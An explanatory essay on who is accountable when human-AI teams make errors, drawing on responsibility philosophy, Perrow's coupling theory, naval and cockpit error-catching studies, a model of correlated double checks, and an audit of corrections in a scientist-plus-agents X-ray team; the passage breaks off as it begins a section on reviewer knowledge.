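# Accountability for errors in tightly coupled human and AI work

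## What does it mean to hold someone accountable for a joint human and AI failure?

Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and to bear the consequences. When one person working alone makes an error, it is usually clear who is accountable. It is less clear in a human-AI team, in which people and one or more AI systems use each other's outputs to produce one result. A radiologist who reads scans alongside diagnostic software is part of such a team, and so is an operator on shore who supervises a ship that steers itself. Many people shape the result, including designers and managers who made their choices years earlier.

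Even before AI, it was very hard to trace responsibility for a complex system fairly to any one actor, because so many actors influence it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses the established name for this, the "problem of many hands". It describes AI as a worse case of the problem, because machine-learning systems produce outputs that nobody specified in advance, and some act on those outputs without a person in between.

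Here, an error is a wrong step within the team, and a failure is a wrong result that leaves the team. If someone catches an error in time, it does not become a failure.

### A clinic case

In an invented case, a patient weighs 154 pounds (70 kilograms), but the hospital's electronic record lists the weight as 154 kilograms. An AI system uses that figure to draft a dose at 1 milligram per kilogram, which gives 154 milligrams instead of the correct 70. A pharmacist approves the draft after about three minutes, and a nurse gives the dose. The pharmacist's quota is 140 drafts in a seven-hour shift, which allows three minutes each with no breaks. The vendor that built the system is the developer, the hospital that put it to work and set the quota is the deployer, and the pharmacist who checked its output is the reviewer.

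Similar failures are ordinary in work without AI. *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights* (Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger, 2016), written for the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, covers 1,291 reports from seven years. Of these errors, 300 involved confusion between pounds and kilograms, 966 reached the patient and 11 caused harm. These are counts of reports, so they don't give an error rate per dose. In one report, a physician had entered 160 pounds as 160 kilograms for a patient who needed alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots. The pharmacy prepared the dose using that weight, the nurses checked it against the same weight, and the patient haemorrhaged.

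The nurses' check in that report could not have worked, because they compared the dose with the same wrong number that had produced it. This is a common-cause error, in which one wrong input makes several later steps or checks wrong in the same way. *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013) discusses a 17-month-old girl whose weight of 25 pounds was entered in an emergency department's record as 25 kilograms. The software calculated correctly from that weight, so the dose was double what it should have been. None of the clinicians noticed, but the girl's mother, a medical student, spotted the wrong weight on the discharge papers the next day.

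### Five things that "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain, reproduced in Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, to show that "responsible" has several meanings. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because it was his job, and for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it. Courts found him legally responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. He held the winter storms responsible, but storms can be responsible only as causes, since no one can sue or resent them.

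Porter and colleagues adapt Hart's list to AI. Their senses, with accountability set apart as a fifth, sort the clinic case as follows.

*Causal contribution.* Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The wrong figure, the draft, the approval and the nurse's act were together enough to produce the overdose, and if any one had been missing, the rest would not have been enough. Each is therefore a cause, and none ranks above the others on this test. The quota is a cause only if a pharmacist with more time would have noticed the figure, which would need to be shown. Causing a harm does not by itself make someone blameworthy, since a person can flip a switch with no reason to expect the explosion that follows (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility*).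 Many people still take "cause" to imply blame. NHS England has advised its patient-safety investigators not to use the word, but Porter and colleagues think this precaution is unnecessary because blame requires much more than causation.

*Role duty.* *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military human-AI teams, expresses this sense with a question from the Edinburgh Declaration on responsible AI: "Whose duty was it (or is it) to do something about this?" The pharmacist had a duty to check drafts, the nurse had duties at the bedside, and the hospital had a duty to arrange the work so that people could do it. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can have tasks but not duties, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. They say a person's duties should be clear, suited to their context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties.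 A duty to check each dose properly and a duty to finish 140 of them may fail the last two conditions. A pharmacist who approves a correct draft unread has neglected a duty without harming anyone, while one who checks with every reasonable care may still let an overdose through.

*Moral responsibility* means being a fitting target of praise or blame. Porter and colleagues divide it into authorship of an outcome and blameworthiness. Authorship makes it reasonable to ask for a person's reasons. Blameworthiness also requires that the person fell short of a moral duty or a general standard of care. A person can deserve blame for something legal and may deserve none even after causing a death.

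*Accountability* is broader than what Porter and colleagues call "moral accountability", which means deserving resentment, punishment or a demand for apology. It also includes giving an institutional account of a failure to a patient's family, an employer or a regulator. A hospital director may owe an inquiry a full explanation of an overdose they neither caused nor could have foreseen, while a careless designer may never be questioned.

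*Liability* is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment. In common-law countries, people usually seek compensation by suing for negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Crimes normally require a guilty state of mind as well as an act. But a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being at fault (strict liability), and an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong (vicarious liability). Steel, in *Culpability and Compensation*, calls it almost undeniable that English private law can require compensation without moral culpability.

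It is less clear whether liability can also exist without causation. Porter and colleagues list causal responsibility among its necessary conditions, yet *What's my role?* (2024), which builds on their work, allows that someone can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. These claims are compatible if the cause can be someone else's conduct. If the pharmacist was negligent, that negligence caused the harm and the hospital pays as the employer. Johnson goes further and describes strict liability as applying to people with no causal connection to the event, but her example is a company that made a defective product despite taking every precaution. Because the company made the product that caused the harm, the example supports liability without fault better than liability without causation.

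### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they acted freely (the control condition) and were aware of what they were doing (the knowledge condition). Porter and colleagues put the control condition practically, as whether the person could have chosen not to be a cause. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) adds that ignorance or inability excuses people only if it is not their own fault, which is the proviso that matters most in hospitals.

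The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. For John to be blameworthy, it seems that he must have known he was starting a treadmill with someone on it, rather than thinking he was switching on a light. He must also have understood what made this wrong and what might result and, on some accounts, have believed that he had an alternative. As for the consequences, philosophers usually require only that he could reasonably have foreseen them.

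The pharmacist is in something like John's position. The act was deliberate under the description "approving 154 milligrams" but not under the description "approving more than twice the right dose", because the pharmacist didn't know the dose was wrong. The error was also harder to foresee from the figure alone than in the toddler's case. Bokser points out that 98 per cent of girls of 17 months weigh less than 12.9 kilograms, so 25 kilograms should have stopped anyone who looked, whereas some adults do weigh 154 kilograms.

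Most philosophers think John's ignorance does not excuse him if it was his own doing, for example because he threw away the gym's instruction booklet unread or walked past a warning sign. Philosophers call this a "benighting act", an earlier act or omission that leaves a person ignorant of the wrong done later. Michael Zimmerman raises a problem for this view. If blame requires awareness, John is to blame for throwing away the booklet only if he knew at the time that he was doing wrong, or if his ignorance then was itself culpable, which raises the same question about a still earlier act. Nobody is to blame unless the chain ends with a person knowingly doing wrong, which may be rare in ordinary life.

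Opponents reply that this excuses too many people. A babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds her the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though the allergy didn't come to mind at the time. In their view, having the knowledge in memory is enough for blame. The same question arises with a pharmacist who, after months of correct drafts, has slipped into glancing at the dose and skipping the weight. The pharmacist may never have knowingly done wrong, but certainly knew that people confuse pounds with kilograms. Leaving aside the quota, Zimmerman's argument supports excusing the pharmacist, while the babysitter example supports some blame.

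The same conditions apply to the hospital and the vendor. The hospital plainly controlled the quota, but we aren't told what its managers knew about the quality of three-minute checks. When a harm would normally be someone's responsibility but no one meets the conditions, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

### Tight coupling

Lack of time makes the pharmacist's control doubtful. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who began studying accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, described this problem in terms of coupling. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly or directly that there is little slack in which to stop an error. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) lists the features of such systems: processes cannot wait, steps must come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, there are few spare staff or supplies,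 and, most importantly, designers must have built in the means of recovery beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise a remedy because they have time and more than one way of doing the job.

Perrow distinguished coupling from interactive complexity, the tendency of a system's parts to affect each other in ways that no designer expected and no operator can follow. He argued that a system with both tight coupling and interactive complexity will sooner or later have an accident, however hard everyone tries to prevent it. He called this a "normal accident". *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that Perrow is too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, which adds complexity, while engineers can also remove hazards and loosen the coupling. Its example is air traffic control, where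 controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US government summary of the theory for clinicians, describes hospitals as the one kind of health care organisation that is tightly coupled. The clinic case is tightly coupled at two points, for different reasons. The figure passes from the record to the draft without anyone having to read or type it, so there is no slack between them. Three minutes separate the draft from the approval, but nothing in the case made the dose urgent. Unlike a chemical reaction, this order could have waited. The coupling at that point came from a quota that people set and could have changed.

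The failure was also not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because one wrong number passed from each step to the next without any baffling interaction. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) argues that even the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011 was not a normal accident, because the utility had received warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis and chose to ignore them. He writes that complexity and coupling aided the disaster but did not cause it. Coupling can therefore explain why nobody stopped an error in time, but it does not settle whether somebody should have loosened the coupling.

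### Distributed cognition

Distributed cognition is the study of how people and artifacts remember, calculate and decide together. Its founders define it chiefly by its unit of analysis. Most psychology studies the individual mind, but *Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) takes as its unit all the elements that work together in a process, wherever they are, and so treats a ship's bridge or an airline cockpit as one cognitive system. On this account, a cockpit's memory lies partly in the pilots' heads, partly in the objects they handle and partly in what they pass to one another, so a complete theory of one pilot's memory would not explain it. The process can also stretch over time, so that an earlier product alters later thinking. If we apply this to the clinic, the system that worked out the dose consists of the record, the AI system, the pharmacist and the nurse, and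 the wrong weight is one such earlier product.

### Why "who did this?" gets different answers

Researchers who study teams, philosophers of responsibility, and the officials and courts that record incidents could each name a different culprit for this overdose without being wrong.

A team researcher wants to know how the number 154 got from the record to the patient, and whether anyone along the way could have seen it and had reason to doubt it. The answer describes how the work was arranged, with the pharmacist as one component among several. That is the right answer for someone who wants to redesign the work, but it doesn't establish who is to blame, because this method doesn't cover what any one person could fairly have been expected to do.

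Philosophers ask whether each person involved meets the conditions of control and knowledge. They may conclude that several people are to blame, or one, or nobody. A team researcher would find it odd to conclude that nobody is to blame, since the causes are all visible.

What an incident record contains depends on what its keeper needs. A court hearing a negligence claim considers the defendants the claimant chose to sue, so a party no one sued does not appear in the judgment. Safety databases mostly avoid naming people. Bailey and colleagues sorted 1,291 reports by type of error, such as a documented weight that was too high, and could find no contributing factor for 239 of them. Hospitals had supplied the drug, the care area, the type of event, a harm score and a description in their own words. A quota could appear only in the description, and only if the person writing it thought to mention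 one. Coupling is just as hard to find in these records. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, nobody has developed a method of incident analysis from Perrow's theory. If the clinic case had been reported in Pennsylvania, it would probably have been classified as a confusion between pounds and kilograms.

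## How do teams of people and instruments make errors and catch them?

A clinician who spots a wrong figure and corrects it immediately may never file a report, so records like Pennsylvania's contain little about the errors that teams catch. To study those errors, someone has to watch ordinary work, as the psychologist Colleen Seifert and Edwin Hutchins, a founder of distributed cognition, did on the bridges of US Navy ships in the 1980s.

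### Navigation teams at sea

While a naval ship is under way, its crew keeps a plot of where it has been and where it is heading. One person usually does this alone, but near a harbour the calculations can become too much for one person, so a team takes over. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) describes such a team, with up to ten members, taking a helicopter carrier through San Diego harbour, as Hutchins later recorded in a book. Two members, one on each side of the ship, sighted landmarks through a telescopic instrument and reported each landmark's bearing (its compass direction from the ship) over an intercom to a recorder on the bridge. The recorder wrote the bearings in a log and repeated them aloud, and the plotter then drew them on the chart to fix the ship's position. The team usually repeated this cycle every three minutes.

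In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins report on navigation teams they watched during real operations on several ships. They took notes every time and made audio recordings on three ships, one of them with video. Hutchins had many years of experience in ocean navigation and could recognise a wrong step. All the teams did their job satisfactorily, and their final positions showed little sign of trouble, but Seifert and Hutchins found "surprisingly high rates of error" in the work. The teams caught and corrected virtually all of these errors themselves.

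Seifert and Hutchins give no counts, so nobody can turn "virtually all" into a rate. Their study is good evidence that a reliable team can contain many unreliable steps, but because they watched only teams that succeeded, it can't show how often an error gets past such a team. Errors do sometimes get past naval teams. A scoping review published in 2026, *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, discusses the American destroyer USS Fitzgerald and the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad, each of which collided with a merchant ship. According to the review, each crew's radar and displays held enough data to warn of the collision, but the crew never used that data to form a shared understanding of the danger.

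Seifert and Hutchins attribute the errors to learning on the job rather than to carelessness. Experienced sailors leave and novices replace them, and the novices can learn to work as part of the team only by doing so. A navigation team therefore has to train replacements while it steers the ship.

### Why the plotter wants three lines

Ship navigation teams catch many of their errors while plotting the ship's position on a chart. If a lighthouse lies due east of the ship, the ship must be somewhere on the line that runs due west from the lighthouse. A bearing on another landmark gives the plotter a second line, and the ship is where the two cross. But almost any two lines cross somewhere, so if one bearing is wrong, the plotter still gets a single position, and nothing on the chart shows that it is false.

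Navigators take three bearings to fix a ship's position. Lines drawn from three perfect bearings would meet at one point, but real bearings are slightly inaccurate, so their lines form a small triangle. A badly wrong bearing moves its line away from the other two and makes the triangle larger. If a landmark is two nautical miles away, an error of half a degree moves the line about 30 metres from the ship's true position, while misreading 037 degrees as 047 moves it about 640 metres. The plotter can see the larger error in the drawing without having to look for it.

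The position can be wrong even when the triangle is small. If the chart shows all three landmarks 200 metres too far north, the lines will meet neatly 200 metres north of the ship. To catch this, the team needs evidence that doesn't depend on the landmarks. Keller and Bazerman mention a depth measurement taken at the same moment as the bearings, satellite positions, and dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's course, speed and time elapsed. Repeating the fix every three minutes also helps, since a fix far from the ship's projected track looks odd and a new one soon follows.

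### Four conditions for catching an error

Seifert and Hutchins concluded from their observations that a person needs four things to detect an error. The person must have access to the wrong step or to some trace of it. They must know the process, or at least have some expectation about its result, so that the error looks like a discrepancy. They must be paying attention, and they must look at the work from a perspective that makes this kind of discrepancy noticeable.

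Access to each other's work depends a good deal on who can see and hear whom. Members of the navigation teams caught many errors by following what their neighbours were doing. They had more chances to do this when they worked within sight or earshot of each other, but they were also more easily distracted. Designers of other workplaces have unintentionally removed this access. *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, Hutchins's report for NASA, gives the example of the older Boeing 727, whose trim wheel made a noise when it turned, so both pilots could hear that one of them was adjusting the aircraft's balance. Later cockpits lost many such sounds. Captains of automated aircraft also complained that they had trouble supervising their first officers' entries into the flight computer because they couldn't easily see the other pilot's keypad and screen.

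Seifert and Hutchins point out that the stress of a heavy workload may lead people to make more errors and leave them less attention for noticing other people's. This applies directly to the pharmacist's quota. Some tasks, such as plotting, ease the problem by forcing people to attend to the error.

Perspective is the least obvious of the four. The person reading the compass scale may see a bearing as just three digits, which Seifert and Hutchins call the perspective of a meter reader. The plotter has to treat the same digits as a direction across the harbour, so a bearing that points inland looks absurd to the plotter but ordinary to the reader. Seifert and Hutchins suggest replacing the sighting instrument's partial display with a full 360-degree dial, to remind readers that the number is a direction. They also warn that a reader who knows roughly what the bearing should be may start to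 see the expected number instead of the one on the scale, and the team would lose an independent observation.

The mother who spotted her toddler's wrong weight met all four conditions. She saw the figure, knew what a child of that age weighs, read the papers closely, and had one particular child in mind. The clinicians also had access to the figure and surely knew enough to doubt it.

In the invented clinic case, the pharmacist and the nurse together have everything needed to catch the error, but the hospital arranged the work in a way that never combines what they know. The pharmacist can confirm that the dose matches the recorded weight but can't see the patient, and so has no strong reason to doubt the weight itself. The nurse can see that the patient plainly doesn't weigh 154 kilograms, but if the order on the nurse's screen shows only a dose, the nurse has no recorded weight to compare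 with the patient.

### Knowing how an error came about

Navy navigators had another advantage, which seems to have been unplanned. Novices began with the simplest jobs, such as taking bearings, and moved on to recording and then plotting. The bearings passed through these jobs in the same order, so anyone in a position to see an error had once done the job that produced it. Seifert and Hutchins call these conditions "especially favorable" for detecting and diagnosing errors, though they note that cooperative work need not be organised this way.

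Diagnosis matters because a team can fix an error without learning why it happened. In one example, a ship is directly west of its harbour at noon, and an officer asks how much farther west it can go and still be back by 4 p.m. A novice measures how far the ship travels in an hour and marks off four such lengths from the harbour entrance. A more experienced sailor sees the mark and objects at once that the ship could never go that far and be back in time.

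Suppose the harbour is one hour behind the ship, and the ship has four hours to go farther out and return. It needs one hour to cover the distance it has already come and can split the other three evenly between going out and coming back, so it should turn after an hour and a half. The novice's mark is three hours ahead of the ship, and a ship that went there would get home at 7 p.m. The sailor who objected had worked out that the novice was answering a different question, how far a ship can travel in four hours. Someone who knows this can correct the novice's method as well as the mark.

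Team members often have no time to explain an error to the novice who made it, because they usually notice it in the middle of another task. Seifert and Hutchins heard some corrections that amounted to a complaint or an order to do better. The team can still correct the ship's current position by recalculating it, but such a correction does little to help the novice get the next one right.

### The evaluator

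Some ships had an evaluator, a qualified navigator who checked the work but did none of the calculations. The evaluator watched how the others worked and judged whether the resulting position fitted the world outside. *Learning from Error* (Seifert and Hutchins, 1989), a conference version of the paper, compares this role to that of a ship's captain or the senior captain in an airliner, who provides an "external validation" of others' work.

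An evaluator who only watches is an expert the team could otherwise use on the calculations. If the evaluator joined in, the team might make fewer errors, but it would probably also catch fewer. Keeping the evaluator out has the opposite effect, though the evaluator may then notice an error much later than someone involved in the calculation would. The number of errors that go undetected is the number the team makes multiplied by the share it misses. In an invented example, a team that makes 20 errors in a watch and misses 5 per cent of them leaves one undetected. If the evaluator joins in, and errors fall to 12 but the team misses 10 per cent, 1.2 go undetected. The ship's position is then slightly less reliable, even though the team makes 40 per cent fewer errors. With some other figures, it would be more reliable. Seifert and Hutchins say they know of no way to quantify the trade-offs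 they describe.

The pharmacist in the clinic checked a dose without calculating it, much as an evaluator checks a team's work without doing it. But an evaluator follows one team's work as it happens and can look out at the harbour, while the pharmacist sees each order only briefly, on a screen, after the calculation is done.

### How a cockpit remembers its landing speeds

A single number is easier to follow from start to finish in an airline cockpit than in the navigation team, because much of the cockpit's information passes through instruments and printed cards rather than from person to person.

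An airliner's wings are designed for fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, pilots extend slats and flaps, movable panels on the edges of the wing that give it more lift at low speed. Each setting has a minimum speed that keeps the aircraft safely clear of a stall, in which the wing loses its lift. These minimum speeds and the target landing speed rise with the aircraft's weight, so the crew has to look them up before every landing.

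Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes how the two pilots of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 jet set their approach speeds. The description is stylised, and draws on an airline's operations manual, recordings of crews in simulators and more than 100 flights that Hutchins observed. He had never seen a crew fail to set the speeds, but he gives no figures on how often crews set them incorrectly.

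The work starts 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the crew has time to spare. The pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from the fuel panel, for example 121,600 pounds. The booklet of speed cards usually has a page for every 2,000 pounds, so this pilot opens it to the page for 122,000 and props it up where both pilots can see it. The card lists 227 knots as the minimum with flaps and slats fully in, 177 with only the slats out, and so on down to a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at their widest setting. The non-flying pilot reads the speeds aloud and the flying pilot repeats them. Each pilot marks the speeds by sliding small pointers, called speed bugs, around the rim of their own airspeed dial.

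Once the bugs, the markers on the airspeed dial, are set, nobody has to recall the numbers. As the aircraft slows, the flying pilot watches the needle approach a bug and calls for the next flap setting. Hutchins argues that the bugs let pilots judge whether the needle is close to a pointer, but don't improve the pilots' own memories. Without the bugs, pilots would have to remember one number, read another and compare them. In his terms, the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, mostly in the card and the bugs.

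This arrangement also loosens the coupling, because the crew looks up the answer while things are quiet and uses it later, when it is busy. Unlike spoken words, the card stays in view, so either pilot can check it again at any time. However, a bug set in the wrong place stays there too.

### What the cross-check catches

On final approach, the non-flying pilot reads out the checklist item for the speed bugs. Each pilot compares their own bugs with the other pilot's and with the card, then confirms that they are "set and cross-checked". Whether this exposes an error depends on where the error began. Hutchins thinks the most common errors in reading the card are probably transpositions, such as reading 152 as 125.

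| Wrong step | Comparison that exposes it |
|---|---|
| One pilot sets a bug to 125 knots instead of 152 | One airspeed dial with the other |
| The non-flying pilot reads out 125 and both pilots set it | Either dial with the speed card |
| The non-flying pilot opens the booklet at the wrong page | The weight printed on the card with the weight on the fuel panel |
| The fuel panel shows the wrong weight | None of these; a pilot would need some other idea of the weight |

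The cross-check covers the errors in the top two rows, but not a wrong page. Suppose the non-flying pilot misreads 121,600 pounds as 101,600 and opens the booklet at 102,000. Stalling speed rises with the square root of weight, so by a rough calculation the card will give a landing speed of about 117 knots instead of 128. Both pilots set 117. Their bugs match each other and the card, and both pilots can truthfully answer that the speeds are set and cross-checked. Later, the non-flying pilot will call out any deviation of more than five knots, but will measure it from the wrong target.

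Each card lists one weight and all the speeds that go with it, so a pilot who finds the right weight also has the right speeds, but an error in the weight makes every speed wrong. This is a common-cause error, like the one the nurses failed to catch in the alteplase report. Pilots could catch it by comparing the card with the fuel panel a few inches above, but the checklist item doesn't require them to. Hutchins says that how many of these extra comparisons a crew makes may depend on how much time it has and whether the pilots feel that things are going well.

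In his NASA report, Hutchins states the general principle that people detect errors by comparing representations of the same thing "developed from different sources or via different processes". A pharmacist who recalculates the dose by hand uses a different process and will catch a mistake in the software's arithmetic, while a nurse who weighs the patient uses a different source and will catch a wrong weight.

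The same report describes a procedure that one major airline introduced in the late 1980s to stop aircraft from straying from their assigned altitudes. The pilot who sets a new altitude on the autopilot panel announces it and keeps pointing at the display until the other pilot has read the number aloud. By Hutchins's count, this raises the opportunities for catching an error from four to eight. He gives no figures for altitude errors before and after, and the eight opportunities are not independent. If the pilot who sets the altitude misheard the controller, the announcement, the display and the reading aloud will all give the same wrong number. The other pilot can catch the mistake only if they heard the controller too. For this kind of reason, Hutchins recommends that both pilots listen to air traffic control whenever possible. He also advises designers more broadly to have different people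 process the same information separately, while keeping the task simple for each of them.

### How much a second check is worth

Suppose a pharmacist misses 20 of every 100 wrong doses, and a nurse who checks the same doses also misses 20. If their misses are independent, the nurse misses a fifth of the 20 the pharmacist missed, and 4 wrong doses reach patients. If the nurse misses exactly the doses the pharmacist missed, all 20 reach patients, as they would without the second check.

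Real pairs of checks usually fall somewhere between. Let m be the share of errors that each person misses, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they coincide. The share that both people miss is then

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If a pharmacist and a nurse each miss a share m of wrong doses, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that gets past both is m² + ρm(1 − m). The first term is the share that would get past both by chance. The second is the covariance, the additional share that gets through because both people tend to miss the same errors. With m = 0.2, the total is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5, 12 of every 100 wrong doses get through, three times as many as with independent checks. An audit of either person alone would not show this. The nurse still catches 80 of every 100 wrong doses overall, but only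 8 of the 20 that the pharmacist missed.

Common-cause errors can produce this correlation. Suppose there are 900 wrong doses, and 100 of them come from a wrong weight that neither the pharmacist nor the nurse can detect. Each of them misses a tenth of the other 800, which is 80, and since these misses are independent, both miss 8. Each person has then missed 180 of the 900, or 20 per cent, and together they have missed 108, or 12 per cent. If the hospital adds a third person who checks in the same way, that person will probably catch 7 of the 8 ordinary errors and none of the 100 wrong weights. A 50 per cent increase in checking staff would therefore reduce the total only from 108 to about 101, while a bedside scale would reduce it far more by revealing the wrong weights.

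More careful checking can help less than making the checks independent. If the pharmacist and nurse each halve their miss rate from 20 to 10 per cent but the correlation between their misses stays at 0.5, 5.5 of every 100 wrong doses get through. If each still misses 20 per cent but their misses become independent, only 4 do.

The correlation can also be negative, when each person tends to notice what the other overlooks. If each misses 20 per cent of errors, the correlation can go as low as −0.25, and then at least one of them catches every error. This is the most a team could gain from differences in perspective, such as those between the sailor who reads digits and the plotter who thinks in directions.

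All these figures are invented, and hospitals would struggle to replace them with real ones. To estimate ρ, they would need to know about the wrong doses that both people missed, and those are the least likely to be recorded unless a patient comes to harm. The checks also influence each other. A nurse who sees that a pharmacist has already approved a dose may check it less carefully, which raises both the nurse's miss rate and the correlation.

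### What the method leaves out

The four detection conditions identify what a person lacked when they missed an error, but not whether they should have had it. Suppose one pharmacist overlooks a wrong weight because the quota allows only three minutes, and another overlooks it while reading football scores. Both lacked attention, so the description of how the error got through is the same.

The method also doesn't distinguish what people do for each other from what they owe each other. Seifert and Hutchins noticed that navigators seemed to take responsibility for every part of the work to which they could contribute, beyond their own jobs. This habit explains much of why the teams were so reliable, but a sailor who fails to catch a colleague's wrong bearing hasn't necessarily neglected a duty. A novice's wrong bearing isn't good evidence of negligence either, because the Navy puts novices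 on the bridge to learn and has more experienced sailors there to correct them.

The review of remote maritime work goes further than the method allows when it argues that the Fitzgerald and Helge Ingstad collisions should be understood as failures of a whole distributed system "rather than as individual human errors". The same collision can involve both, since a bridge team can fail to put together what its instruments show while one of its officers ignores an order that would have prevented the collision. This is true even if we think of the whole bridge as a single agent.

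The method does supply facts needed to judge fault. Its account of access and expectation provides much of the evidence needed to apply the knowledge condition. It can show that the nurse's screen never displayed the weight, which weakens any claim that the nurse should have noticed it. An investigator who already knows the outcome is still prone to hindsight bias, however, and may find the missed comparison more obvious than it was. The account can also show that someone chose what the screen would display, but not whether that person had good reason to leave the weight off.

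## What changes when some members of the team are AI systems?

Seifert and Hutchins could follow a navigation team by listening, because its members spoke their numbers aloud. In a human-AI team, much of the work passes between programs as files and messages, too quickly for an observer to write down. But the software can keep a complete record, and researchers at American laboratories have used one to trace the errors of a team of one scientist and five AI agents.

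### An audit of an X-ray team

An AI agent here is a language model that can run programs and send messages as well as answer questions. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes five agents at Brookhaven National Laboratory working on an instrument that fires X-rays at a sample and records how they scatter. For most of the work, the team mapped how tiny crystal rods were arranged in a film. The scientist set goals in ordinary language. A lead agent turned them into tasks for four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the images, chose the next spot to measure and drew live plots. The team worked for more than 50 active hours over three sessions, and the software kept all 4,794 messages.

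The agents ran on Claude, a model made by Anthropic, and a newer version of Claude labelled the transcripts. Two raters (the same model with differently worded instructions) sorted each message by purpose without seeing who had sent it. Two further passes listed the contributions in the messages, including corrections, which the codebook defines as contributions showing that an earlier claim or action was wrong. For each correction, the model searched for the message that introduced the error, the one that first caught it and the one that reported the fix. A link counted only if at least two of three verifiers accepted it.

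This process found 392 corrections. The table gives shares of each session's corrections.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Scientist introduced the error | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Lead agent introduced it | 61% | 45% | 45% |
| A specialist agent introduced it | 28% | 40% | 40% |
| Scientist caught it first | 20% | 9% | 18% |
| Lead agent caught it first | 47% | 41% | 48% |
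| A specialist agent caught it first | 33% | 51% | 34% |
| Two or more participants took part | 61% | 68% | 59% |

For the other 6 to 10 per cent of corrections, no message introduced the error. "Took part" means introducing, catching or fixing the error, so in most cases it passed through more than one participant before someone fixed it.

The lead agent introduced 190 errors across the three sessions. It caught 88 of them itself, the specialists caught 75 and the scientist caught 27. Overall, the scientist was first to catch 57 of the 392 errors, or about 15 per cent. The scientist also introduced 21 errors, such as naming the wrong data folder and giving a value off by a factor of ten, and the agents caught 19 of them.

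The 15 per cent doesn't measure how good the scientist was at catching errors. The scientist's share fell to 9 per cent in the second session, when the lead agent had a fifth of its usual memory for the conversation and the specialists spent much of their time correcting its statements about their programs. About 37 per cent of all corrections changed only a belief, such as a misread result, and required no repair. Like the navigation study, the audit can't show how many errors got past the whole team.

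### How reliable the labels are

The audit's two raters, both copies of one model, agreed very closely, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because two copies of one model can agree on a wrong label, Luthra and colleagues also asked two people and two OpenAI models to label samples.

The people agreed much less. On 60 messages, 17 of which the researchers had chosen because they were hard, the two human annotators scored 0.47 with each other and 0.44 and 0.48 with the audit. The OpenAI models scored 0.68 and 0.71 with the audit. So the AI raters agreed with one another more than the people agreed with each other or with the audit, even though the models came from rival companies. The annotators' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, so they were probably not outsiders.

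The audit results were better for the correction chains, which connect an error to whoever introduced, caught and fixed it. A person checked 21 chains and confirmed 18. Two OpenAI models each checked all 392, and one confirmed 84 per cent and the other 79 per cent. Among the chains that both models confirmed, the share involving two or more participants is 58 to 70 per cent, almost the same as before.

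This reassurance applies only to totals, which matters for accountability. If between one in seven and one in five chains has a faulty link, errors in the labels can roughly cancel out over hundreds of corrections. An employer who disciplined someone based on a single chain from the audit could not rely on errors cancelling out. Luthra and colleagues base their findings on aggregate shares, and note that they studied one scientist, one instrument and one kind of agent software.

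### Access

The X-ray scientist in principle had access to every step, but the messages came to about 6.6 million tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is as much as 1,600 words for every minute of the 50 hours, several times faster than people read. An investigator can read the complete record after the event, but the person on duty can only sample it.

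The scientist often caught errors by looking at the live plots. In the third session, for example, the team had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 millimetres, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist noticed on the plot that the measurements were still on a grid 0.05 millimetres apart, and the agent that chose the positions corrected its program. The setting was right but had no effect, so checking it again would not have revealed the error.

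Documents can also mislead people who have full access to them. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that sharing information with people and agents doesn't give them a shared basis for action. They draw on studies of two research teams and on their own work at Microsoft. A plan may stay in the project folder after the team has stopped believing in it. An agent that retrieves the plan has the same text as everyone else, but may not have the conversation in which somebody dropped it. Lindley and colleagues call their cases illustrative and have not yet tested the framework they built on them.

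The pharmacist in the clinic case has only a screen showing a dose consistent with the recorded weight, without the plot or the conversation.

### Knowledge

Expectations can mislead a person reviewing AI advice, as they can mislead a sailor reading a bearing. The reviewer's expectations come from the advice they are supposed to be checking.

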